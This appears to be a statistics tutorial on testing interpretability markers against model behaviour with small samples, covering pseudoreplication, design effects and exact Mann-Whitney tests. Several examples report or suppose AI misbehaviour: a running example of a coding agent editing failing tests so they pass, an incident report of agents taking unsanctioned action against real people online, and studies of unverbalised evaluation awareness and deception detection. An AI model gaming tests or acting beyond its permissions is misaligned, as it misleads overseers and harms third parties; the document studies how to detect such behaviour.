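# Testing whether an internal marker predicts a model's behaviour from few runs: rank tests, Holm's correction and pre-registered re-runs

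## What a marker study measures and why its counts are small

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a language model, the main data are the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or a piece of one). Prediction is one of the field's stated aims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

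Many studies report that a single number inside a model goes along with what the model does next. For example, when the number is high, the model may be more likely to refuse or to cheat on a coding task. Checking such a claim takes only elementary statistics. But the researchers may have only ten cases of the behaviour, or four, and with so few cases these methods can mislead people who use them without trouble on large samples.

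A run is one complete generation or agent episode, from the prompt to the final output. A behaviour category is a label that a person or program gives a run's output, such as "refused" or "complied", and the category's count is the number of runs with that label. An internal marker is a number that researchers read from the model's activations and propose as a predictor of behaviour. The statistics need one marker value and one label per run. Since a single run's activations contain millions of numbers, researchers must choose which layer and token to use, and whether to average over tokens or take the maximum.

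### Three common markers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its weight on a given token is the feature's activation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Researchers choose a feature's name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The dictionaries also contain features for lying and power-seeking, but Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into these, because a model can know about lies without telling them. For example, a "deception" feature may be active only because the model is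 reading a detective story.

Researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on labelled activations and use its score on a new run as the marker. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a single-author preprint, Kirin (2026) reads about 25,000 numbers per answer from a small reasoning model, and the probe converts them into one probability that the answer will be correct.

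A lens translates the activations of a middle layer into words. The older logit lens applies the model's last step, which scores possible next words, directly to a middle layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which first corrects for what the remaining layers would do. For an activation h, it computes softmax(W · norm(J h)), where W is the model's output matrix and J is the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change at that layer on the final layer at the current and later tokens. This gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a researcher can use the total score of words such as "test" and "evaluation" as a marker.

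Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged blackmail scenario in which the lens gave "fake" and "fictional" before the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written anything. One transcript shows what a reading looks like. To find out whether such words are associated with a behaviour, a researcher needs the same reading from many runs, including runs in which the model does something else.

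### Three claims that are easy to confuse

With any of these markers, researchers can make at least three claims:

1. The marker differs between prompts.
2. The marker differs between runs with different outcomes.
3. The marker predicts the outcomes of new runs.

A marker can differ between two prompts even when the model behaves the same way on both. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) uses 124 pairs of prompts written for the Italian model Minerva-7B, each pair a risky request and a nearly identical harmless one. The marker was the margin between the lens scores of words that signal compliance and those of words that signal caution. In two of the twelve risk categories, the margin differed reliably between the two prompts of a pair. But the model complied with both prompts in 59 pairs and refused both in 43, so it responded the same way to both prompts in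 102 of the 124 pairs. The paper aims to show that the model registers something its answers do not reveal, and its result is not evidence that the margin predicts refusals.

How far apart the claims can lie is clearest in Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained a model to print a section sign in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, which gave them a label for every run. They then tried out existing probes. One of these came from earlier work, and its makers had built it from prompts that openly state whether the model is talking to a user or to an evaluator. It separates such prompts by construction. As a predictor of the section sign it was useless on three of four sets of prompts, with an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49. (The AUC is the chance that a random run with the outcome has a higher score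 than a random run without it, so 0.5 is a coin toss.)

On the fourth set, a collection of reasoning puzzles, the same probe reached 0.93, but the puzzles begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the section sign with an AUC of 0.973. So a marker can differ between outcomes merely because it differs between prompts and the prompts determine the outcome. As a sensible control, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes fitting a second classifier on the text of the prompt alone (years, length, keywords) and crediting the probe only with what it predicts beyond that. Kirin's control is stricter because it compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain the result. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs that it had not seen in training.

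Testing prediction is stricter still, because the researcher has to settle the marker and the way of reading it, then try them on runs that had no part in either choice. Cross-validation partly meets this requirement. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of when the small model GPT-2 fails to complete a sentence with the right name, predicts failure from SAE features by splitting the data into five parts and scoring each part with a classifier fitted on the other four. The runs being scored are new to the classifier, but they come from the same batch as the runs it was fitted on. A fresh batch is a harder test. When Kirin added a probe to simple predictors such as answer length, the AUC rose by 0.141 on the first 170 questions and by 0.095 on 510 new ones. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, went further and kept a test set sealed, wrote down the pass mark beforehand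 and used the set once. The probe was supposed to recover the path that a model had *not* taken in a small symbolic world. It failed, scoring 0.020 against 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice.

A marker also has to be read before the behaviour it predicts. An audit of Kirin's 510 new questions found that in 871 of 1,557 answers, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in the text the probe was reading. A probe in that position may only be checking a finished answer, so Kirin moved the reading to the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet committed to a conclusion. The 74% comes from this later version. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any text. However, it predicts how often a system prompt brings out a behaviour, not which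 single run will show it.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

In a marker study, the null hypothesis is that the marker is unrelated to the behaviour. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. People often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which the test does not provide. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, a significant result is a false positive, and the convention allows this in at most one in twenty such tests.

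An effect size, such as the AUC or Cohen's d, measures how big a difference is, which none of the above does. For paired prompts, Cohen's d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Power is the probability that a test reaches significance when an effect of a stated size is real.

A larger effect can have a higher p-value when it is measured on fewer pairs, as in Davide and Collovà's results. Their sycophancy category had 20 pairs, with an average difference of 1.102 (leaving out the minus sign) and a standard deviation of 1.377, so d is 0.80. The p-value was 0.002. The category they call harm awareness had only four pairs, with an average of 2.516 and a standard deviation of 1.706. Its d is 1.47, nearly twice as large, but its p-value was 0.06, which missed significance.

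Significance depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the effect. Davide and Collovà's test statistic is t = d × √n, where d is the effect size and n is the number of pairs, and t is 3.58 for sycophancy and 2.95 for harm awareness. Having fewer pairs also raises the threshold. For p to fall below 0.05, t has to exceed 2.09 with 20 pairs and 3.18 with four. Davide and Collovà call their tests heavily underpowered and don't interpret the non-significant categories as showing no effect.

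### Why the counts stay small

Running the model more often may seem an easy way to avoid small counts. Sampling takes very little compute when the answers are short, and Donnelly and colleagues could compare behaviour over 3,176 prompts.

Researchers should sometimes collect more runs, but a study is usually limited by the smaller of its two groups, the runs with the behaviour and the runs without it. A thousand runs with three cases of the behaviour tell us very little about those three cases. Many of the behaviours that safety researchers care about are rare. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet in 10 of these runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and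 one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI was not looking for an internal marker, but anyone who did look for one here could not simply pool the 10 runs, because the activations of two different models have no common scale.

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, collecting ten cases takes about a thousand runs. Donnelly's model printed its section sign in 0.2% of runs on one set of agent scenarios, and at that rate ten cases take about five thousand. Very common behaviours cause the same problem. Kirin's model is right about 95% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems, which leaves few wrong answers to compare with the right ones, and the within-question test there was inconclusive. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how sixty models react when a user pushes back, set a rule in advance that any behaviour appearing in under 5% of a pool of conversations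 was untestable in that pool. The rule excluded one prediction about Google's models, that they apologise while giving in, because the models hardly ever gave in during the relevant scenes.

Long episodes also keep the counts small. An agent in one of AISI's simulated networks works through many steps, but each episode yields only one run. A team also cannot always continue until it has enough cases. AISI's staff stopped all the related evaluations once they had seen what the agents were doing. Collecting more cases would have meant letting agents attack more strangers.

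Someone then has to label the runs. AISI combined automated scanning of the transcripts with manual analysis by experts. Such labels are slow to produce and not always reliable. When two people independently judged 25 of Minerva's answers for Davide and Collovà, they agreed on whether an answer was now correct in 84% of cases, but in only 68% when they had five grades to choose from. For some behaviours, even a patient expert may not be able to decide. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the analogy of a dog that whines at the door and then goes off to play in the garden. Perhaps it meant to mislead its owner, or perhaps it has learned that whining opens doors. An observer would have to see what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Deception in a model raises the same question, and the model may also only be playing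 a role it was given. Each confident label therefore requires a small investigation, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the field currently lacks the examples it needs.

Finally, counts shrink when researchers split their data and exclude some of it. Davide and Collovà's 124 pairs are spread across twelve categories, with ten pairs in most, twenty in one and four in another. Kirin began one test with 680 answers, four to each of 170 logic questions. About a quarter of the sampled answers on this task never reached a readable conclusion and were excluded, and part of the remainder was used to train the probe. The test set had about 19 wrong answers, and the 95% interval for the improvement of 0.141 was wide, from 0.004 to 0.290.

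### Ten runs

In an invented example, a coding agent gets ten repair jobs. Each is a different task in a fresh run, so the runs are independent. In four of them, the agent edits the failing test instead of fixing the program. The marker is the average activation of one SAE feature over all tokens up to the agent's first edit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Runs | Marker values |
|---|---|---|
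| With the behaviour (edits the test) | 4 | 0.91, 0.74, 0.66, 0.42 |
| Without the behaviour | 6 | 0.70, 0.51, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.12 |

The averages are 0.68 and 0.39, which looks promising, but the groups overlap. In the run at 0.70, the agent left the test alone, although the marker value was higher than in two runs where the agent edited the test. If the feature were unrelated to editing tests, how often would ten runs be sorted at least this well by chance?

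## Which observations count as independent

Any answer to that question assumes that the ten runs are ten separate pieces of evidence. In the invented example they are, because each run has its own repair job. If there were instead only two jobs, and the agent edited the test in all four runs of one and none of the six runs of the other, the table of marker values could look the same. But the jobs also differ in length, subject and programming language, and the feature may simply respond to one of these. The ten values would then amount to a single comparison between two jobs.

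Two observations are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Statisticians call treating related observations as independent "pseudoreplication". Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes it as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. His example has two rats, with ten measurements each, from a population whose true average is 50. A test on all 20 measurements gives a p-value of 0.00000027 and a 95% interval for the average from 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true value. A test on the two rats' averages gives a p-value of 0.287 and an interval from −46 to 119. Taking more measurements of the same two rats would narrow the first interval but not the second, because the sample would still contain only two rats.

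Lazic found this mistake in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36% that gave too little information to tell. Ten years later, *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) put the share above half in some fields of biology. The paper suggests that researchers resist the correct analysis when their hypothesis is about the smaller units. A scientist who tests a drug on pregnant rodents may care about the pups, but the mothers are what did or didn't get the drug. Interpretability researchers face a similar temptation because they often care about tokens, while the behaviour belongs to the whole run.

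### Where the data cluster

A single run can contain thousands of tokens. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of the text before them, so their activations tend to be alike. All the tokens in a run also share its label, so ten runs of a thousand tokens each give 10,000 marker values but only ten outcomes.

Runs from the same prompt are related too, because the prompt affects all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the effect on test scores. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is (B + W/K)/n, where B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between answers to one question. Extra answers reduce only the W/K term. In Miller's example, with question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can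 cut it by more than two thirds.

The prompts themselves may be related. Researchers often write a template and fill in different names, or ask several questions about one fact. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, made from 250 problems in ten languages each. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, 1.88 times as large on MGSM and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text.

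A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a program makes, so the same prompt with a new seed normally gives a new run. Those runs are independent samples of the model's behaviour on that prompt, but they share the prompt. Researchers may also use different seeds to fit several probes to the same runs. Fitting five probes this way shows how stable the fitting is, but doesn't add any runs.

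Models are the top level of grouping. Two models of one family may share training data and architecture, so a result that holds in both isn't quite two independent confirmations.

### The design effect

The more alike the members of a cluster are, the less information each additional member adds. The usual measure of this similarity is the intracluster correlation. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. It is 0 when runs from the same prompt are no more alike than runs from different prompts, and 1 when all the runs from a prompt have the same marker value. For Lazic's rats it was 0.83.

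With k observations in each cluster and an intracluster correlation of ρ, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

The formula comes from survey sampling, and *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies the same reasoning to language models. The effective number of observations is the actual number divided by the design effect. With 10 prompts, 10 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. For estimating an average, the 100 runs are therefore equivalent to about 100 / 3.7 ≈ 27 independent ones.

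A test that treats all 100 observations as independent uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.92. If it gives a test statistic of 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.01, the correct statistic is about 1.3, with a p-value of about 0.19.

Treating correlated runs as independent produces more false positives. Lazic cites a calculation for two groups of ten, where the members of each group have a correlation of 0.30 with each other. A t-test at the 5% level then gives a false positive 37% of the time. A researcher faces the same problem when running two prompts ten times each, if one always produces the behaviour and the other never does. Running the same prompts more often makes the problem worse. With a hundred runs of each, the same calculation gives a false positive about 77% of the time, because the extra runs only add evidence that the two prompts differ, which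 the researcher already knew.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller's figures for MGSM imply a correlation of about 0.28 among the ten versions of a problem. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments on whole classes of students, puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20. However, both figures come from outcomes such as test scores, and activations may behave differently.

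Under this formula, adding new prompts raises the effective number more than repeating the same ones. Running the ten prompts a hundred times each raises it only from 27 to about 33, and more runs can never take it past 10 / 0.3, or about 33.3. A hundred different prompts with one run each would give 100, provided that the prompts are unrelated.

All of this rests on several assumptions:

- **Clusters of equal size.** *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version for unequal clusters, 1 + ((CV² + 1) × m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by m. If one prompt supplies 55 of the 100 runs and nine others supply five each, the design effect is 10.45 and the effective number falls below ten. This matters for rare behaviours, since one prompt may supply most of the cases.
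- **Independent clusters with the same correlation.** Ten prompts from two templates break this assumption.
- **A known correlation.** Ten prompts give only a rough estimate of it.
- **One outcome per prompt.** When the goal is to compare runs with and without the behaviour, the formula applies if all the runs of a prompt fall on the same side. If a prompt produces both outcomes, its runs can serve as each other's controls.

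Aarts and colleagues simulated this last case, in which every cluster contains both conditions. If the difference between the conditions is the same in every cluster, ignoring the clusters reduces power but doesn't produce extra false positives. If the difference varies from cluster to cluster, ignoring that variation can raise the false-positive rate to between 20% and 50%. A marker that goes up with refusals on some prompts and down on others would have this problem.

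Using 27 as the sample size in an exact test would also be wrong, because that number describes the precision of an average and the study still has only ten prompts.

### A classifier that recognises the response

The interpretability researcher Paul Bogdan showed how strong the dependence between tokens in a response can be. He had R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answer 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and recorded the layer 10 activations at every token. He then fitted a simple classifier to the resulting vectors, of which there were over 10,000, to identify which of the 50 responses each came from. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation it was right more than 90% of the time, against 2% for guessing, which was high enough that Bogdan worried he had made a mistake. A different kind of classifier got 65%, also far better than guessing.

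Ordinary cross-validation splits the vectors at random, so about four fifths of each response's tokens go into training and the rest into testing. Suppose a researcher wants to predict from each token whether the final answer will be correct. Every token of a response has the same label, so the classifier can learn to recognise tokens from response 17, learn that response 17 was wrong, and then do well on its remaining tokens. It could do well even if the 50 labels were random, but what it had learned would not help it predict the label of a fifty-first response.

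Runs from one prompt can cause a milder version of this problem. When the prompt largely determines the outcome, as in Donnelly and colleagues' reasoning puzzles, a probe that only identifies the prompt will do well on held-out runs from the same prompt.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to use one value per cluster. A researcher can average the marker over the tokens of a run, or keep a single token, as Bogdan did in one of his projects. For a claim about prompts, the researcher then averages over the runs of each prompt. Anyone can check the resulting test, but the sample shrinks to the number of clusters, and a prompt with two runs counts as much as a prompt with fifty. Averaging can also change what the test measures. If a prompt leads to refusals in six runs out of ten, its average marker can help predict that rate, but not which six runs will be refusals. To test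 whether the marker distinguishes between runs of the same prompt, the researcher can average it separately for each outcome and compare the two averages within each prompt. In simulations by Aarts and colleagues, a paired test of this kind had the correct false-positive rate but lost some power with only ten clusters.

Permutation tests are another option. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, repeats the analysis each time, and uses the share of shuffles that give a result at least as strong as the real one as the p-value. The shuffling has to preserve the clusters. When each prompt has one label, the labels should move between whole prompts, because shuffling them between single runs would make the shuffled data look less clustered than the real data. When outcomes vary within prompts, the researcher can shuffle them inside each prompt, but then prompts with only one outcome contribute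 nothing.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids the difficulty by taking only one activation vector from each of its 100 prompts. The probe has 8,192 inputs, so it would fit 100 examples perfectly even if the labels were meaningless. To measure how well the method scores on meaningless labels, the researchers shuffled the labels and repeated the entire procedure, including the tuning of the probe, 200 times per layer. These repeats take computing time, and with few clusters the number of possible shuffles is also a limit. Six prompts can be split three and three in only 20 ways, so no one-sided p-value can fall below 0.05, whereas ten prompts can be split five and five in 252 ways.

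For probes, the usual protection is grouped cross-validation, which keeps all members of a cluster on the same side of the split. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors, holds out entire base problems so that no template appears in both training and testing. As a second check, it trains the probe on four types of error and tests it on the fifth. Scores will usually be lower and will vary more between splits, since each held-out part contains only a few problems. The researcher also has to know which grouping matters, because a split by problem doesn't help if the probe has learned to recognise the type of error. Bogdan points out that grouping corrects the evaluation but doesn't stop the classifier from learning peculiarities of single responses during training.

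Mixed models, also called multilevel models, estimate the variation at each level. The simplest kind gives each prompt its own baseline but keeps the marker's effect the same across prompts, while a fuller kind also lets the effect vary by prompt. Aarts and colleagues prefer these models to averages because they use all the data. They recommend at least 10 clusters, with five observations per condition in each, and 30 clusters to also estimate how much the clusters differ, but small marker studies often have fewer.

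The results can also depend on choices that a reader may not notice. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) compared three multilingual language models in English and Spanish on six versions of a task about sexism in tweets. A mixed model that allowed each language model its own baseline, but assumed the same difference between English and Spanish for all three, gave a p-value of 0.011 for that difference. Repeated-measures ANOVA, an older method that judges the difference by how much it varies between language models, gave 0.045 on the same data. However, ANOVA failed when the researchers deleted 5% of the data, while the mixed model still detected the difference in 95% of trials with 10% deleted. Three language models are very few for deciding whether the difference is the same in all of them.

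Researchers can also keep an ordinary average and correct only its standard error. Miller recommends a formula that gives a larger standard error when the scores within a cluster are more alike. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead repeatedly resamples the data, keeping each question together with all its paraphrases. Neither approach is reliable with few clusters. In simulations of small evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the clusters remained reliable.

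### A hundred lists of animals

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) counted observations carefully in their marker study, *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*. They asked five small models to name as many animals as they could. The models tend to name several animals of one kind, such as sea animals, and then switch to another kind. For four of the models, the researchers used the Jacobian lens to test whether activations predict the switches. One marker was how many unnamed animals of the current kind were among the lens's 25 highest-scoring words. The lower this number, the more likely the model was to switch.

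Each model produced 100 lists from the same prompt, each with a different seed. Gemma-2-9B named 36 animals per list on average, or about 3,600 in total. Leckie and colleagues state that they treat each seed as one observation in every significance test. For example, to compare the lens scores of animals named at a switch with those of other animals, they computed one difference per list and tested the 100 differences. The p-values were still tiny for most layers, so these results don't depend on counting every animal as a separate observation.

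Two of their other analyses are less strict. To test whether adding a direction to the activations makes switches more frequent, they pooled the switches from all seeds into one table of counts and applied Fisher's exact test, which assumes that every count is independent. In Gemma-2-9B, the switch rate rose from 0.29 to 0.70, an effect large enough that it would probably survive a test by seed, but the published p-value is too small if switches within a list are related. Their probe for upcoming switches reached an AUC of up to 0.72 in the same model, but the cross-validation held out kinds of animal rather than lists, so animals from one list could appear in both training and testing. This probably inflates the result less than in Bogdan's example, because every list contains both switches and non-switches, and recognising a list therefore doesn't reveal the label.

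### What the claim is about

Whether a seed is the right unit depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Running 100 seeds gives 100 independent observations of how Gemma-2-9B responds to this one request for animals, but they all use the same prompt, so adding more seeds would not help support a claim about requests for lists in general. Leckie and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to natural speech or other search tasks.

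Psychologists have argued about which observations count as independent since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". As Benito-Santos and colleagues retell it, two researchers test the same hypothesis with 20 words each and get significant results that contradict each other, because both treated their 20 words as the whole language. A marker study with 20 prompts can go wrong in the same way, however many runs it has per prompt. If the claim is about a class of prompts, the units have to be prompts, or templates if several prompts come from the same one.

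To support a claim about language models in general, a study must count each model as one observation, and almost no marker study has enough models. If a marker has no real relation to the behaviour, and its direction in each of five unrelated models is equally likely to go either way, all five will match the predicted direction one time in 32. The lowest p-value that a test of direction can give with five models is therefore about 0.03. Leckie and colleagues' five models are not all unrelated, since they come from only three families. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models, but they warn that with 11 to 20 models, tests at a nominal 5% level produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time, because the standard corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters.

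The coding agent's ten repair jobs count as ten observations for a claim about this agent on similar jobs, but as one observation for a claim about coding agents in general.

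## The Mann-Whitney test and rank AUC with small groups

If the feature were unrelated to editing tests, it would still sort the ten runs at least this well by chance one time in fifteen. Calculating this probability only requires counting pairs of runs, then counting the ways to arrange the labels.

### Counting pairs

Take each of the four runs in which the agent edited the test and compare its marker value with each of the six others, which makes 24 pairs. The runs at 0.91 and 0.74 are higher than all six. The run at 0.66 is higher than five, since it loses to the one at 0.70, and the run at 0.42 is higher than four. The Mann-Whitney statistic U is the number of pairs in which the run with the behaviour has the higher value, with ties counting half:

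U = 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 21

Dividing by the number of pairs gives the rank AUC, where n1 is the number of runs with the behaviour and n2 the number without it:

AUC = U / (n1 × n2) = 21 / 24 = 0.875

Most programs calculate U from ranks. When all the runs are sorted from lowest to highest, the four with the behaviour have ranks 5, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 31. The lowest sum that four runs can have is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so U = 31 − 10 = 21. Many books call the procedure the rank-sum test because of this calculation.

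AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots, for each threshold, the share of behaviour runs above it against the share of other runs above it. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that this area equals U / (n1 × n2). Some papers report Cliff's delta instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1 and comes to 0.75 here.

### The exact p-value

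There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten runs are labelled "edits the test". If the marker is unrelated to the behaviour, all 210 are equally likely; *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (von Schroeder, 2020) sets out the general case. The p-value is therefore the share of these arrangements that separate the groups at least as well as the real one.

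One arrangement gives the maximum U of 24, one gives 23, two give 22 and three give 21, so seven give a U at least as high as the observed 21. Another seven are equally extreme in the other direction, with a U of 3 or less. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 14 / 210 = 0.067, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A one-sided test counts only the first seven and gives 7 / 210 = 0.033. Researchers can defend that p-value if they predicted the direction before looking and would have dismissed an equally strong result the other way. They can easily misjudge this with SAE features, because a label such as "tampering with tests" seems to predict a direction. If the feature had been less active in the runs with tampering, someone would probably have found that interesting too.

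### The normal approximation

For larger groups, many programs replace the counting with a normal distribution. If the null hypothesis is true, the AUC has an average of 0.5 and, without ties, a variance of

(n1 + n2 + 1) / (12 × n1 × n2)

For four runs against six, the variance is 11 / 288 = 0.038, so the standard deviation is 0.195. The observed AUC is 0.375 above 0.5, or 1.92 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of 0.055. Some programs first move U half a step towards the middle, because U moves in steps while the normal curve is smooth. This continuity correction raises the p-value to 0.070.

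Neither figure is far from the exact 0.067, but the approximation can be much less accurate in smaller groups. With three runs against three and perfect separation, the AUC is 1.96 standard deviations above 0.5 and the uncorrected p-value is 0.0495, which a researcher could report as significant. But two of the 20 possible splits separate the groups perfectly, one in each direction, so the exact p-value is 2 / 20 = 0.10, the smallest the exact test can give for groups of this size. The continuity correction gives 0.081, which is still too low.

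### The smallest attainable p-value

The same reasoning works for groups of any size. Without ties, exactly two arrangements separate the groups perfectly, so the smallest two-sided p-value is

2 / C(n1 + n2, n1)

where C(n1 + n2, n1) is the number of ways to choose n1 runs out of all of them. The last column below gives the lowest observed AUC for which the exact two-sided p-value is 0.05 or less.

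| Group sizes | Arrangements | Smallest attainable p | Smallest AUC that reaches 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.10 | none |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 1.00 |
| 4 against 6 | 210 | 0.0095 | 0.92 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | 0.92 |
| 6 against 6 | 924 | 0.0022 | 0.86 |
| 4 against 20 | 10,626 | 0.0002 | 0.83 |
| 10 against 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 0.77 |
| 20 against 20 | about 138 billion | below 0.0000000001 | 0.68 |

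*Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* points out that with seven or fewer runs in total, the test always gives a p-value above 0.05, however much the groups differ. The smallest possible value is 2 / 35 = 0.057, with three runs against four. With four against four, perfect separation gives a significant p-value of 2 / 70 = 0.029, but a single pair in the wrong order raises it to 4 / 70 = 0.057. No value between these two is possible, so the test's false positive rate is 2.9%, not 5%. A correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold, sometimes below the smallest p-value the test can give.

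Adding runs without the behaviour lowers the AUC required for significance, but only to a limit. With four cases, the required AUC is 0.92 against six other runs and 0.83 against twenty. As n2 grows, the variance falls only as far as 1 / (12 × n1), so with four cases the required AUC never drops below about 0.78. This limit matters for rare behaviours, where it is easy to collect runs without the behaviour but hard to collect cases.

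Large groups have the opposite problem, since a marker can be significant even when it separates the outcomes poorly. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose descriptions of how two versions of a model differ. A second model scored new answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted each description, and the researchers kept the descriptions that passed a one-sided Mann-Whitney test. Some of these had an AUC of only about 0.58, not far above guessing. Without correction for multiple tests, an AUC that low is significant with about 70 answers in each group.

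### What the null hypothesis is

*Statistics decrypted*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that the Mann-Whitney test responds to the shape of the distributions as well as their location, and that it compares medians only if the shapes are the same. Textbooks often present it as a comparison of medians, as does the dental guide, but in general this is wrong. Suppose a feature is active in nine of twenty runs with the behaviour and in one of twenty without it, and that it is weaker in that one run than in any of the nine. Both medians are zero, because more than half the values in each group are zero, yet the AUC is 0.71 and the exact p-value is about 0.001.

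The usual null hypothesis is that the marker has the same distribution in both groups. The exact p-value depends on this, because the 210 arrangements are equally likely only if the labels are interchangeable. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that this null hypothesis is too broad and that the test examines whether the AUC is 0.5. He simulated two groups of 1,000 values with the same centre but very different spreads (standard deviations of 0.1 and 3), and the AUC averaged 0.50 over 10,000 repetitions. He also cites a 1951 result by Van Dantzig that, with enough data, the test will detect any AUC other than 0.5 and, at strict significance levels, no other difference between the groups.

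The ordinary p-value can be invalid when the AUC is 0.5, although Grendár is right about what the test can detect. In his simulation the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0155, whereas the usual formula, which assumes identical distributions, gives 0.0129. A test based on that formula would reject about 10% of the time, so Grendár derives a different variance for his version of the test. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (Nowak, Pauly and Brunner, 2022) similarly treats an AUC of 0.5 as the null hypothesis and identical distributions as an extra assumption of the ordinary test.

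Unequal spreads can distort the test's false-positive rate, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the six runs without the behaviour all have marker values very close to 0.5, while the four runs with it are scattered widely on both sides. Each of the four is equally likely to fall above or below all six, so all four land on the same side one time in eight. The groups then separate perfectly and the exact p-value is 0.0095, so the test rejects 12.5% of the time even though the true AUC is 0.5. If the four are tightly clustered and the six are scattered, the test rejects only when all six land on the same side, which happens 3% of the time.

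Nowak and colleagues found the same pattern in less extreme simulations that used the normal approximation. Both groups had the same centre, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. With 60 values in the narrow group and 15 in the wide one, the test gave false positives 14% of the time. With the sizes reversed, the rate was 1%. The pattern was weaker in small groups, with a rate of 8% for ten narrow values against seven wide ones and 4% for seven narrow against ten wide.

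In marker studies of rare behaviours, the smaller group can easily be the more variable one, because there are few runs with the behaviour and they may have different causes. An agent can have several reasons for editing a test, for example. If the marker is more variable in those runs, it is related to the behaviour, and the test is correct to reject identical distributions. But that rejection doesn't support the claim that high values predict the behaviour. A plot of the individual values usually shows whether the groups differ in spread or one is shifted towards higher values, and with ten runs there's no reason to leave it out.

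### Ties and features that are mostly zero

Two runs would almost never have exactly the same value of a continuous marker, but they can tie on an SAE feature because nearly all features are zero on any one token, as in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries. Averaging over a long run produces more non-zero values, but a specialised feature may be inactive for the whole run, and then both its average and its maximum are zero. Counts also produce ties. Leckie and colleagues' marker, the number of unnamed animals among 25 words, has only 26 possible values.

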